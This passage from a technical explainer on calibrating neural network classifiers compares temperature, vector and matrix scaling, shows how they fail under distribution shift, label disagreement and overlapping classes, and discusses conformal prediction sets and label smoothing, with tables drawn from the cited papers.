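| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | K² + K | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

These corrections can change the network's answers. If the logits are 4 for cat and 3 for dog, and vector scaling multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.9, they become 2 and 2.7, so the answer changes from cat to dog.

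Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form Wz + b that never changes the predicted class. When all the logits are zero, every class ties for first place. The correction has to preserve that tie, so all the entries of b must be equal. Similar tests, with logits of 1 for two or three classes and 0 for the rest, show that the off-diagonal entries within each column of W must be equal too. What remains is

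$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\alpha^{\top}$$

where I is the identity matrix, **1** is a column of ones and α is any vector. The second term adds the same amount to every logit, which softmax ignores, so only the factor β has any effect. A more flexible correction that preserves every answer must therefore be nonlinear.

Preserving every answer is not always an advantage, because a correction that stops a network from overrating dogs may also make it more accurate. *Structured Matrix Scaling* shows when the extra parameters are needed in the two-class case. Suppose the classes are equally common and the logit is normally distributed with variance 16, around a mean of 4 for one class and −4 for the other. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds at a logit of z are

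$$\frac{(z+4)^2 - (z-4)^2}{2 \times 16} = \frac{z}{2}$$

so a temperature of 2 corrects the network perfectly. If one class were more common, the formula would gain a constant, as in Platt's method. If the variances differed, it would also gain a term in z², which none of these corrections can supply.

### Guo's comparison of the corrections

Guo and colleagues tested the corrections on 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering images and text. They also tried histogram binning, which sorts probabilities into bins and replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. The table shows the ECE for six of the combinations. For the two sets of news articles, 20 News and Reuters, the classifier was a small network that averages word representations.

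| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.022 | no result | 0.044 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.211 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Text network, 20 News | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.036 |
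| Text network, Reuters | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in every case except Reuters, where it rose from 0.0085 to 0.0091. With only 2,189 test articles, a change that small could easily be chance. Log loss fell in all 19 cases, including Reuters, where it went from 0.102 to 0.099.

In 9 of the 19 cases, some other correction had a lower ECE than temperature scaling, but ECE does not measure all the damage a correction can do to a model's predictions. Histogram binning raised the error rate of the ImageNet ResNet from 22% to 48%. On CIFAR-100, it cut the ResNet-110's ECE to 0.027 but lowered its log loss only from 1.50 to 1.44, whereas temperature scaling lowered the log loss to 1.04.

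Vector scaling gained little from its extra parameters. Its fitted factors were almost the same for every class, which made it nearly equivalent to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was "intrinsically low dimensional". They tested convolutional and recurrent networks from 2017 and earlier, on data from the same source as the calibration set. A single temperature can do much worse when the test data come from a different source.

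### Why matrix scaling overfitted

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling raised the uncorrected ResNet-110's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255 and its error rate from 28% to 39%. The calibration set had 5,000 images, about half the number of parameters in matrix scaling. As Silva Filho and colleagues note, matrix scaling amounts to adding another fully connected layer. That layer can overfit the calibration labels just as the network overfitted its training labels.

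Under a standard large-sample approximation, fitting d parameters to n examples by maximum likelihood adds about d/(2n) nats to the test loss, compared with the best possible values of those parameters. With 5,000 examples, matrix scaling should add about 0.011 nats on CIFAR-10. The formula gives about 1 nat for CIFAR-100, though it is unreliable when there are more parameters than examples. Vector scaling on ImageNet, with Guo and colleagues' 25,000 calibration images, should add about 0.04 nats.

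These estimates fit later results well. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues compared corrections on published logits from similar networks. On CIFAR-10, the loss with ordinary matrix scaling was 0.003 to 0.014 nats higher than with a version that restrains the parameters. On ImageNet, the loss with ordinary vector scaling was 0.03 to 0.04 nats higher than with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, ordinary matrix scaling raised the ResNet-110's loss by 35 nats, so the fitted layer must have been extremely confident in many wrong answers.

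Structured matrix scaling, a regularized version of matrix scaling, first applies a temperature and then fits a matrix that starts at the identity. Separate penalties limit the diagonal entries, the off-diagonal entries and the constants. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the calibration set gets larger. With little data, the result stays close to temperature scaling. With more data, it can learn corrections for individual classes.

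The table shows how much each correction changes test log loss, so lower is better. The first row averages the 1,365 tabular experiments. LeNet-5 is a small, older convolutional network.

| Classifier | Temperature | Ordinary matrix | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular classifiers, average | −0.015 | +0.064 | −0.021 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | −0.149 | −0.146 | −0.155 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | −0.602 | +35.4 | −0.608 |
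| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | −0.134 | +8.2 | −0.273 |

For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, a single temperature achieved 99% of the improvement that structured matrix scaling did. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that one parameter is mostly enough to correct deep image networks. For LeNet-5, however, structured matrix scaling achieved twice the improvement of a single temperature. On the tabular data, temperature scaling was the only correction whose ranking across the 65 datasets did not differ significantly from that of no correction.

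In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues ranked the corrections by how often each beat the others on the Brier score. Structured matrix scaling came first on average across three multiclass benchmarks. Ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration, an earlier regularised version of it, barely improved on temperature scaling.

Matrix scaling was too slow to test on ImageNet, where a matrix for the 1,000 classes would need about a million parameters. Ensemble temperature scaling won all but a few comparisons. It takes a weighted average of the original prediction, the temperature-scaled prediction and the uniform distribution. This method is nonlinear in the logits and preserves the order of the classes, so it adds flexibility without changing the predicted class. The ImageNet benchmark contained only eight networks, and the ranking counts how often each method won without measuring the margin.

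### How many calibration examples to use

Temperature scaling needs few examples because it fits only one number. In the two-class case, accuracy on 100 calibration examples would typically fall between 0.76 and 0.84, giving a T between 2.4 and 3.5. By the approximation above, this uncertainty adds an average of 1/200, or 0.005 nats, to the loss, while the correction reduces the loss by 0.32 nats.

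ECE is more sensitive to an error in T. If accuracy on the calibration set happens to be 0.84 when the true accuracy is 0.80, the corrected network's confidence will be 0.04 too high, which gives an ECE of 0.04. With 5,000 examples, the measured accuracy is typically off by less than 0.01. Guo and colleagues' calibration sets ranged from 872 sentences to 25,000 images.

A very accurate network needs a larger calibration set, because the set must include some errors to fit T properly. If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, the loss keeps falling as T goes to 0, and the fitted temperature gives the top class a probability near 1 on every input. A network with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 examples.

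Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that the correction can never make the network more confident. But this rules out correcting an underconfident network, such as the ConvNeXt model that Hekler and colleagues tested. In their work on early stopping, Berta and colleagues instead used a form of Laplace smoothing, which keeps estimates from small samples away from 0 and 1. The classic version adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. In the two-class case with margins of 4, 100 correct answers out of 100 would count as 101 out of 102, giving a T of 0.87 instead of 0.

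### Matching confidence to accuracy

T can also be chosen without using log loss. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the T at which average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \, p_{ik}(T) = \text{accuracy}$$

Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so only one T makes it equal to accuracy, and bisection finds it. This T also minimizes the loss when every margin is the same, as in the two-class case, but the two values can differ when margins vary. In the earlier example with 100 predictions in three bins, the loss was lowest at T = 2.16, where average confidence was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.70. Average confidence would equal accuracy at a T of about 2.0.

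Clarté and colleagues compared the methods on eight combinations of image network and dataset, four of which appear here:

| Network and dataset | T from log loss | T from matching | ECE before | ECE, log loss | ECE, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.102 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 0.079 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 0.199 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
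| RepVGG-A2, CIFAR-100 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.044 |

Matching gave an equal or lower ECE in all eight cases, but the difference never exceeded 0.005. ECE also tends to favour matching, since both depend on the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier scores, which do not have this bias, were almost identical.

The methods differed more on artificial data, where Clarté and colleagues trained logistic regression on labels generated in three ways. When the true probability jumped from 0 to 0.5 to 1 instead of following a smooth curve, the two temperatures differed by around 30% at 20 examples per feature. Matching gave the lower ECE in every setting, but only by about 0.0001 when the labels followed a logistic curve. They explain that minimising log loss amounts to assuming the labels follow a softmax model, so it does worse when they do not. Matching does not rely on this assumption,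 but it also fails when the calibration set contains no errors, because average confidence would then have to equal 1.

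## Where a single temperature fails

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every prediction. Suppose a wildlife camera takes half its photographs by day and half at night, and a two-class network labels all of them with a confidence of 0.90. The network is right on 96% of the daytime photographs and 64% of the nighttime ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the temperature that minimizes log loss is 1.58, which lowers every confidence to 0.80.

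| Photographs | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Best T for these photographs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3.82 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.59 |

The single temperature lowers ECE from 0.10 to 0 and log loss from 0.54 to 0.50 nats, but the network is still overconfident at night and is more underconfident by day than before. Separate temperatures for day and night would lower the log loss to 0.41 nats. The 0.09-nat difference counts as refinement error because the network's probabilities are the same for both groups, so removing it takes extra information, such as the time of day.

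If the groups differ in confidence, the problem can also show up in ECE. Suppose that in a two-class problem, half the inputs have confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.70, and the other half have confidence 0.73 and accuracy 0.90. The best temperature, about 3.1, lowers ECE only from 0.23 to 0.20, because no temperature can make the second half more confident than the first, even though it is more accurate.

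### Overlapping classes

Two classes overlap when the same input could belong to either, like a blurry photograph that might show a cat or a dog. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that no temperature can repair certain networks when many classes overlap. They make four main assumptions:

- The K classes are about equally common, and a fixed share of them each overlap with a few others. At least a fraction 1 − α of the inputs in such a class lies in the overlap.
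- At every training example, the logit of the labelled class exceeds every other logit by more than log K, and the other logits differ from one another by at most a constant.
- The logit of the labelled class barely changes in a small neighbourhood of many training examples, so new inputs there get almost the same prediction.
- K is large, and the training set is much larger still.

Under these assumptions, the expected KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones satisfies

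$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true} \,\|\, \text{predicted})\big] \;\ge\; c\left(1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{K}\right)\log K$$

for some constant c > 0, even if we choose T with full knowledge of the true probabilities. The divergence for a uniform guess also grows like log K, which is why Chidambaram and Ge call the scaled network "asymptotically no better than random".

The number of classes matters because temperature scaling cannot raise only the probability of the class that the network has wrongly ruled out. For example, a training photograph may be labelled cat in a region where half the photographs show cats and half show dogs. The network gives cat a high logit and every other class, including dog, a logit of 0. Raising T increases the probability of dog, but it increases the probability of each of the other K − 2 classes by the same amount. The loss on new photographs from this region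 is lowest when cat has a probability of 1/2 and the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally.

| Classes | Probability of dog at the best T | Excess loss at the best T | Excess loss of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 3.45 | 6.21 |

The excess loss is ½ log(K − 1) nats, which is zero when there are K = 2 classes. At the best temperature, the network's confidence in cat is 0.5, which is exactly right. The theorem therefore concerns the full set of probabilities, and a network that meets its conditions can still have a low ECE.

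The assumption about the remaining logits is also questionable. Chidambaram and Ge trained a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and found that the top logit averaged 14.6 on the training images and the runner-up 0.4, which supports the assumption of a large lead. But if a network gives dog a clearly higher logit than truck on an ambiguous cat photograph, raising T favours dog over truck, and the loss can fall much further than in the table.

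### Mixup

A different training loss avoids the problem. Mixup, a method from 2017, trains the network on blends of two examples. It draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and combines both the inputs and the labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

If λ is 0.7, a cat photograph blended with a dog photograph has the target (0.7, 0.3, 0) for cat, dog and fox. Inputs where cats and dogs overlap lie between training examples of both classes, so the blended targets give probability to both and none to unrelated classes. A network trained on these targets can no longer be almost certain around every training point.

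Chidambaram and Ge proved that a network that fits a version of this loss keeps the expected KL divergence below a constant, though not necessarily a small one, however many classes there are and however much they overlap. The proof assumes that classes that do not overlap are far apart, and it covers a loss that blends d + 1 examples at a time, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, that would mean blending 3,073 images. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending two is enough in practice.

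To test the theory, they paired the classes in three image datasets and gave some training images the label of the paired class. They trained ResNeXt-50 networks for 200 epochs without data augmentation or weight decay and kept 10% of the data for calibration. The table shows the test log loss.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Unscaled | Temperature scaling | Mixup | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
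| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

Mixup did much better in every setting, but the comparison is unfair to temperature scaling. A very high temperature turns any prediction into a uniform guess, which has a loss of log K, so the loss at the best T can't be higher. In six of the nine settings Chidambaram and Ge tested, the scaled loss was above this limit, so the fitted temperatures were far from the best ones. Scaling also lowered the loss by about 10% in all nine, as if the solver had stopped early. The cause may be a convergence problem in the code published by Guo and colleagues, whose implementation Chidambaram and Ge followed. It is unknown how much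 of Mixup's advantage would remain if the temperature were fitted properly.

### When the data change

If someone moves the wildlife camera to a place where it photographs only at night, the temperature of 1.59 leaves the network with a confidence of 0.80 but an accuracy of 0.64. ECE rises from 0 to 0.16, although the network and the temperature are the same. The change in photographs is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is applied to and the data used to train and calibrate it.

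In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on ordinary validation images for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested the networks on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. With temperature scaling, ECE was low for slight distortions but rose significantly as the distortions grew stronger, though scaling still helped compared with no correction. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not give the same benefit, so the ensembles' advantage was not simply due to their size.

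In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022), a single temperature lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.038 to 0.014 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On corrupted versions of the images, accuracy dropped from 93% to 71%, and the same kind of scaling lowered ECE only from 0.185 to 0.127.

Temperature scaling can fail completely on corrupted images when the network is already well calibrated on clean ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite imagery or ordinary photographs. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean satellite or aerial images and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clean images, average ECE was below 0.04. At the middle of five levels of cloud, average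 accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and temperature scaling slightly raised ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 in one comparison and from 0.241 to 0.251 in another. The classifiers showed little overconfidence on clean images, so a temperature fitted to those images could not correct the overconfidence under cloud.

A T below 1 is riskier because it raises confidence when accuracy may be about to fall. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and applied them to the MIMIC-CXR collection. Changes in ECE were small and inconsistent across four tests, but the fitted temperatures were below 1, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), a single temperature worsened a Vision Transformer's calibration under at least eight types of image corruption,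 including snow and JPEG compression. The paper suggests the architecture is responsible, but a T below 1 would have the same effect if the transformer was underconfident on clean images.

### When people disagree about the label

Calibration sets usually record one answer per example, often the majority vote of several people. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that one sentence is neutral towards another, and 40 say that it follows from it. Under majority voting, every pair with this split is labelled "neutral". If the network always predicts the majority answer on such pairs, the calibration loss keeps falling as T goes to 0. If each label were instead the answer of one randomly chosen person, the loss would be lowest at a confidence of 0.60. A set of hard labels can therefore preserve information about disagreement that majority voting discards.

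In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect on data with many human answers per example. CIFAR-10H has about 51 answers for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each sentence pair, drawn from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary hard labels and another on half of the human answers. The Brier score on the other half measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the share of human answers each label received.

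| Model | Data | Accuracy | Brier score, T from hard labels | Brier score, T from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H | 89% | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| DistilBERT | ChaosNLI, SNLI pairs | 75% | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| BERT-base | ChaosNLI, SNLI pairs | 71% | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| BERT-large | ChaosNLI, SNLI pairs | 53% | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| DistilBERT | ChaosNLI, MNLI pairs | 50% | 0.302 | 0.169 |
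| BERT-base | ChaosNLI, MNLI pairs | 53% | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| BERT-large | ChaosNLI, MNLI pairs | 52% | 0.232 | 0.158 |

The temperature from human answers was better in all nine combinations of model and data, including those with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-101. On images, the gap was only 0.002 to 0.003, and the human-answer temperature was about 1.3 times the ordinary one. On text, the gap was 0.045 to 0.134, and the human-answer temperature was roughly 2 to 3.5 times the ordinary one. Isotonic regression, which replaces each probability using a fitted increasing curve, left similar gaps.

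Human disagreement probably explains only part of the gap on text. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous pairs, so a temperature fitted on ordinary validation data is also affected by distribution shift. On the MNLI pairs, the temperature fitted to human answers lowered ECE from between 0.15 and 0.24 to about 0.05 even when ECE was measured against the majority labels, so the ordinary temperature was too low for these pairs by that measure as well. Dogah also fitted the two temperatures with different losses, using log loss for the hard labels and the Brier score for the human answers.

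Dogah lists four limitations. The models are small, with at most 44 million parameters for images and 340 million for text. The text models had only one epoch of further training on 10,000 examples. All the annotators were English speakers. The MNLI results are inconclusive about model size, since the gap shrank as models grew and Dogah calls the accuracy near chance, although guessing among three answers would score about 33%. On the SNLI pairs, the gap grew with size, but accuracy also fell from 75% to 53%, so these results don't isolate the effect of size either.

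### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction reports a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%, instead of a single class with a confidence. It scores each class, with higher scores for less plausible ones, and uses a labelled sample to find a threshold that about 90% of the correct classes' scores do not exceed. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is at or below that threshold. The guarantee holds on average over inputs as long as the sample resembles the new data, and it does not require calibrated probabilities.

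*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) compares three ways of scoring a class. LAC uses 1 minus the class's probability. APS adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the one being scored, so that harder inputs get larger sets. RAPS is APS with a penalty for large sets. The table gives average set sizes before and after temperature scaling. Its last column shows the gap between APS coverage and 90%, in percentage points, averaged over the 5% of classes with the largest gaps.

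| Network and dataset | T | LAC | APS | RAPS | Coverage gap, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90%. Scaling made the APS and RAPS sets larger but their coverage more even across classes. It hardly affected LAC, whose sets are smaller but cover some classes much less reliably.

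An example shows how better-calibrated probabilities can lead to larger sets. Suppose a hard example with probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), whose correct class is third, determines the APS threshold. The threshold is then 0.95, the sum of the first three probabilities. An easy input with probabilities (0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01) needs only one class to reach it. With T = 2, the threshold falls to 0.88, but the easy input's top probability falls much further, to 0.74, so it now needs three classes. Dabah and Tirer proved that the threshold always falls as T rises above 1. They argue that sets grow because scaling affects typical, confident predictions more than the hard examples that determine the threshold, though their proof of this part covers only small changes in the probabilities.

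One recommendation is to use two temperatures, one for the confidence that users see and another for computing prediction sets. Lowering the second temperature makes the sets smaller, while raising it makes coverage more even across classes.

### Temperatures that depend on the class or the input

The simplest way to go beyond one temperature is to fit one for each predicted class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) chooses each class's temperature so that average confidence matches accuracy for that class on the calibration set. This splits the data by class, so with 25,000 calibration images and 1,000 classes, each temperature depends on about 25 images. A class with 95% accuracy then has a 28% chance of showing no errors, which would push its temperature to 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns that separate temperatures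 for classes or confidence bins need more validation data and can overfit. These temperatures also would not help the wildlife camera if the same animals appear by day and at night.

Joy and colleagues instead predict a temperature for each input. Their method takes the features the trained classifier computes and measures how typical they are of each class. A small network, trained to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data, turns these K measurements into a temperature. The table gives ECE for classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

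| Classifier and images | Unscaled | One temperature | Temperature per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.089 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| WideResNet, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.185 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.243 | 0.118 | 0.117 |

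Using a separate temperature for each input gave the lowest ECE in every row, but the gain over a single temperature was modest except on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On corrupted images, most of the calibration error remained, and the differences were often smaller than the variation between training runs.

Varying the temperature by input can also improve the ranking of inputs by confidence, which matters when a system passes its least confident answers to a person. With more than two classes, a single temperature can also change the ranking. Suppose one prediction has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for two classes, and another has 0.60 for one class and 0.04 for each of ten others. At T = 2 their confidences become 0.53 and 0.28, so the order reverses. Joy and colleagues measured how well confidence identifies errors for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. A single temperature lowered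 the score from 93.96 to 93.62, while a separate temperature for each input raised it to 94.03.

*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives the temperature from a conformal set. For each input, the method searches for the T at which the probabilities of the classes in the set sum to 90%, or whatever coverage the user chose. If the set for the photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 is cat and dog, a T of 2 lowers their total from 0.98 to 0.90. The method's weakness is that conformal prediction guarantees the 90% only on average over all inputs, so the true figure for a particular kind of photograph may be different.

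Papers on newer methods report larger gains under shift. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration* sets the temperature from each input's margin, and it improved the Vision Transformer's calibration under every corruption tested, including those where a single temperature made it worse. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports a lower average ECE than either a single temperature or Joy and colleagues' method at all five levels of corruption on CIFAR-100, but the error still rose steadily with the level of corruption for every method, including its own. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) argues that methods that fit a temperature for each node in a network of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, have the same weakness because they learn their temperatures from data like the original test set.

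Refitting T on a labelled sample of the new data avoids this difficulty. The sample can be small because errors are common under a strong shift. For the camera that now works only at night, 100 labelled photographs would contain about 36 errors, and refitting on them would typically bring the confidence within 0.05 of the true accuracy.

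## Training with smoothed labels

Unlike temperature scaling, label smoothing acts during training. It replaces the hard labels with targets that the network can match at finite logits. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced the method for an image classifier. With y as the hard label, the smoothed target is

$$y^{\text{LS}}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

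With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. These targets equal the average label we would get if we kept each label with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaced it with a class drawn at random from all ten.

### A loss with a finite minimum

The cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the smoothed loss splits into two parts. Writing u for the uniform distribution,

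$$H(y^{\text{LS}}, p) = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,H(u,p), \qquad H(u,p) = \log K + \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$$

Dropping the constant log K and dividing by 1 − α gives the form in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), a paper on calibrating language models:

$$H(y,p) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$$

This is ordinary cross-entropy plus a KL term that penalizes predictions for differing from the uniform distribution, with a weight of 1/9 when α = 0.1. The KL term is zero for a uniform prediction and grows without limit as the predicted probability of any class approaches 0.

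The gradient with respect to a logit is still the prediction minus the target. For the photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the prediction is (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and the smoothed target is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The gradient is (0.003, 0.013, −0.016), so a descent step raises the fox logit and slightly lowers the cat logit, whereas a step using the hard label would have raised the cat logit.

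The gradient is zero when the prediction equals the target. Since the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the correct logit then leads every other one by

$$\log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\!\left(\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}+1\right)$$

Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, credit this result to He and colleagues (2019). At α = 0.1, the lead is 4.5 for 10 classes and 9.1 for 1,000. The lead grows with K because the same α is divided among more classes. The table shows the loss on one ten-class example when the correct logit leads all the others by the same amount.

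| Lead of the correct logit | Confidence | Loss, hard label | Loss, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |
| 20 | above 0.9999999 | 0.00000002 | 1.80 |

A larger lead always lowers the loss with the hard label, but with the smoothed label, each extra unit of lead far beyond 4.5 adds 0.09 nats to the loss. In the earlier model with a single weight and two classes, smoothing would make the weight settle at log 19, or about 2.9, instead of growing logarithmically with training time.

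### The bias towards the uniform distribution

Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction matches the average target. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, point out that smoothing changes this average. If q is the true frequency of a class for some kind of input, a flexible model with ample data learns

$$(1-\alpha)\,q + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

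instead of q. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model still picks the most likely class, but its probabilities are wrong unless all classes are equally likely. In the terms used for scoring rules, the smoothed loss is not proper. The table shows the effect of α = 0.1.

| True frequency of the top class | Learned probability, 2 classes | Learned probability, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
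| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The shortfall is α(q − 1/K), so it is largest for the easiest inputs, which make up most of the test set for an accurate network. No single temperature corrects every input exactly. With two classes, restoring 0.68 to 0.70 requires T = 0.89, while restoring 0.941 to 0.99 requires T = 0.60.

Smoothing therefore improves calibration only when the reduction in confidence happens to offset overconfidence from another cause, such as memorised labels. Suppose a ten-class network fits all its training targets, is equally confident on new inputs, and classifies 95% of those inputs correctly.

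| α | Confidence | Accuracy | Position in the reliability diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 below the diagonal |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.95 | almost on it |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 above |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.13 above |

If α is too small, the points on the reliability diagram stay below the diagonal, as they do with hard labels. Too large an α moves them above it and leaves the highest-confidence bins empty, because training keeps the network's confidence from exceeding about 1 − α. We cannot calculate the right α from the error rate alone, because real networks are usually less confident on new inputs than on training inputs.

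### From better accuracy to better calibration

Platt scaling already used softened targets in 1999. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, Platt replaced the targets 1 and 0 with

$$\frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

With 8 examples of each class, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1, and with 998 they are 0.999 and 0.001. Platt's softening shrinks as the data grow, so it leaves no lasting bias, whereas a fixed α softens the targets by the same amount however much data there is.

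Szegedy and colleagues used label smoothing to improve accuracy. They were concerned about overfitting, and also that large gaps between logits make a network slow to adapt, because the gradient on each logit cannot exceed 1 in size. With α = 0.1 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, smoothing lowered their network's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%.

In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues used the same α to train the Transformer to translate English into German. Smoothing raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. It worsened the model's perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, from 4.67 to 4.92. The bias alone could account for this increase of about 0.05 nats per token, since mixing a perfect prediction with 10% of the uniform distribution raises the log loss by up to −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats.

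Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, tested whether smoothing also improves calibration. They compared it with temperature scaling on two image classifiers and a Transformer. They gave the Transformer the correct preceding words and scored its predictions of the next token.

| Task and network | ECE, hard labels | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
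|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| English to German, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

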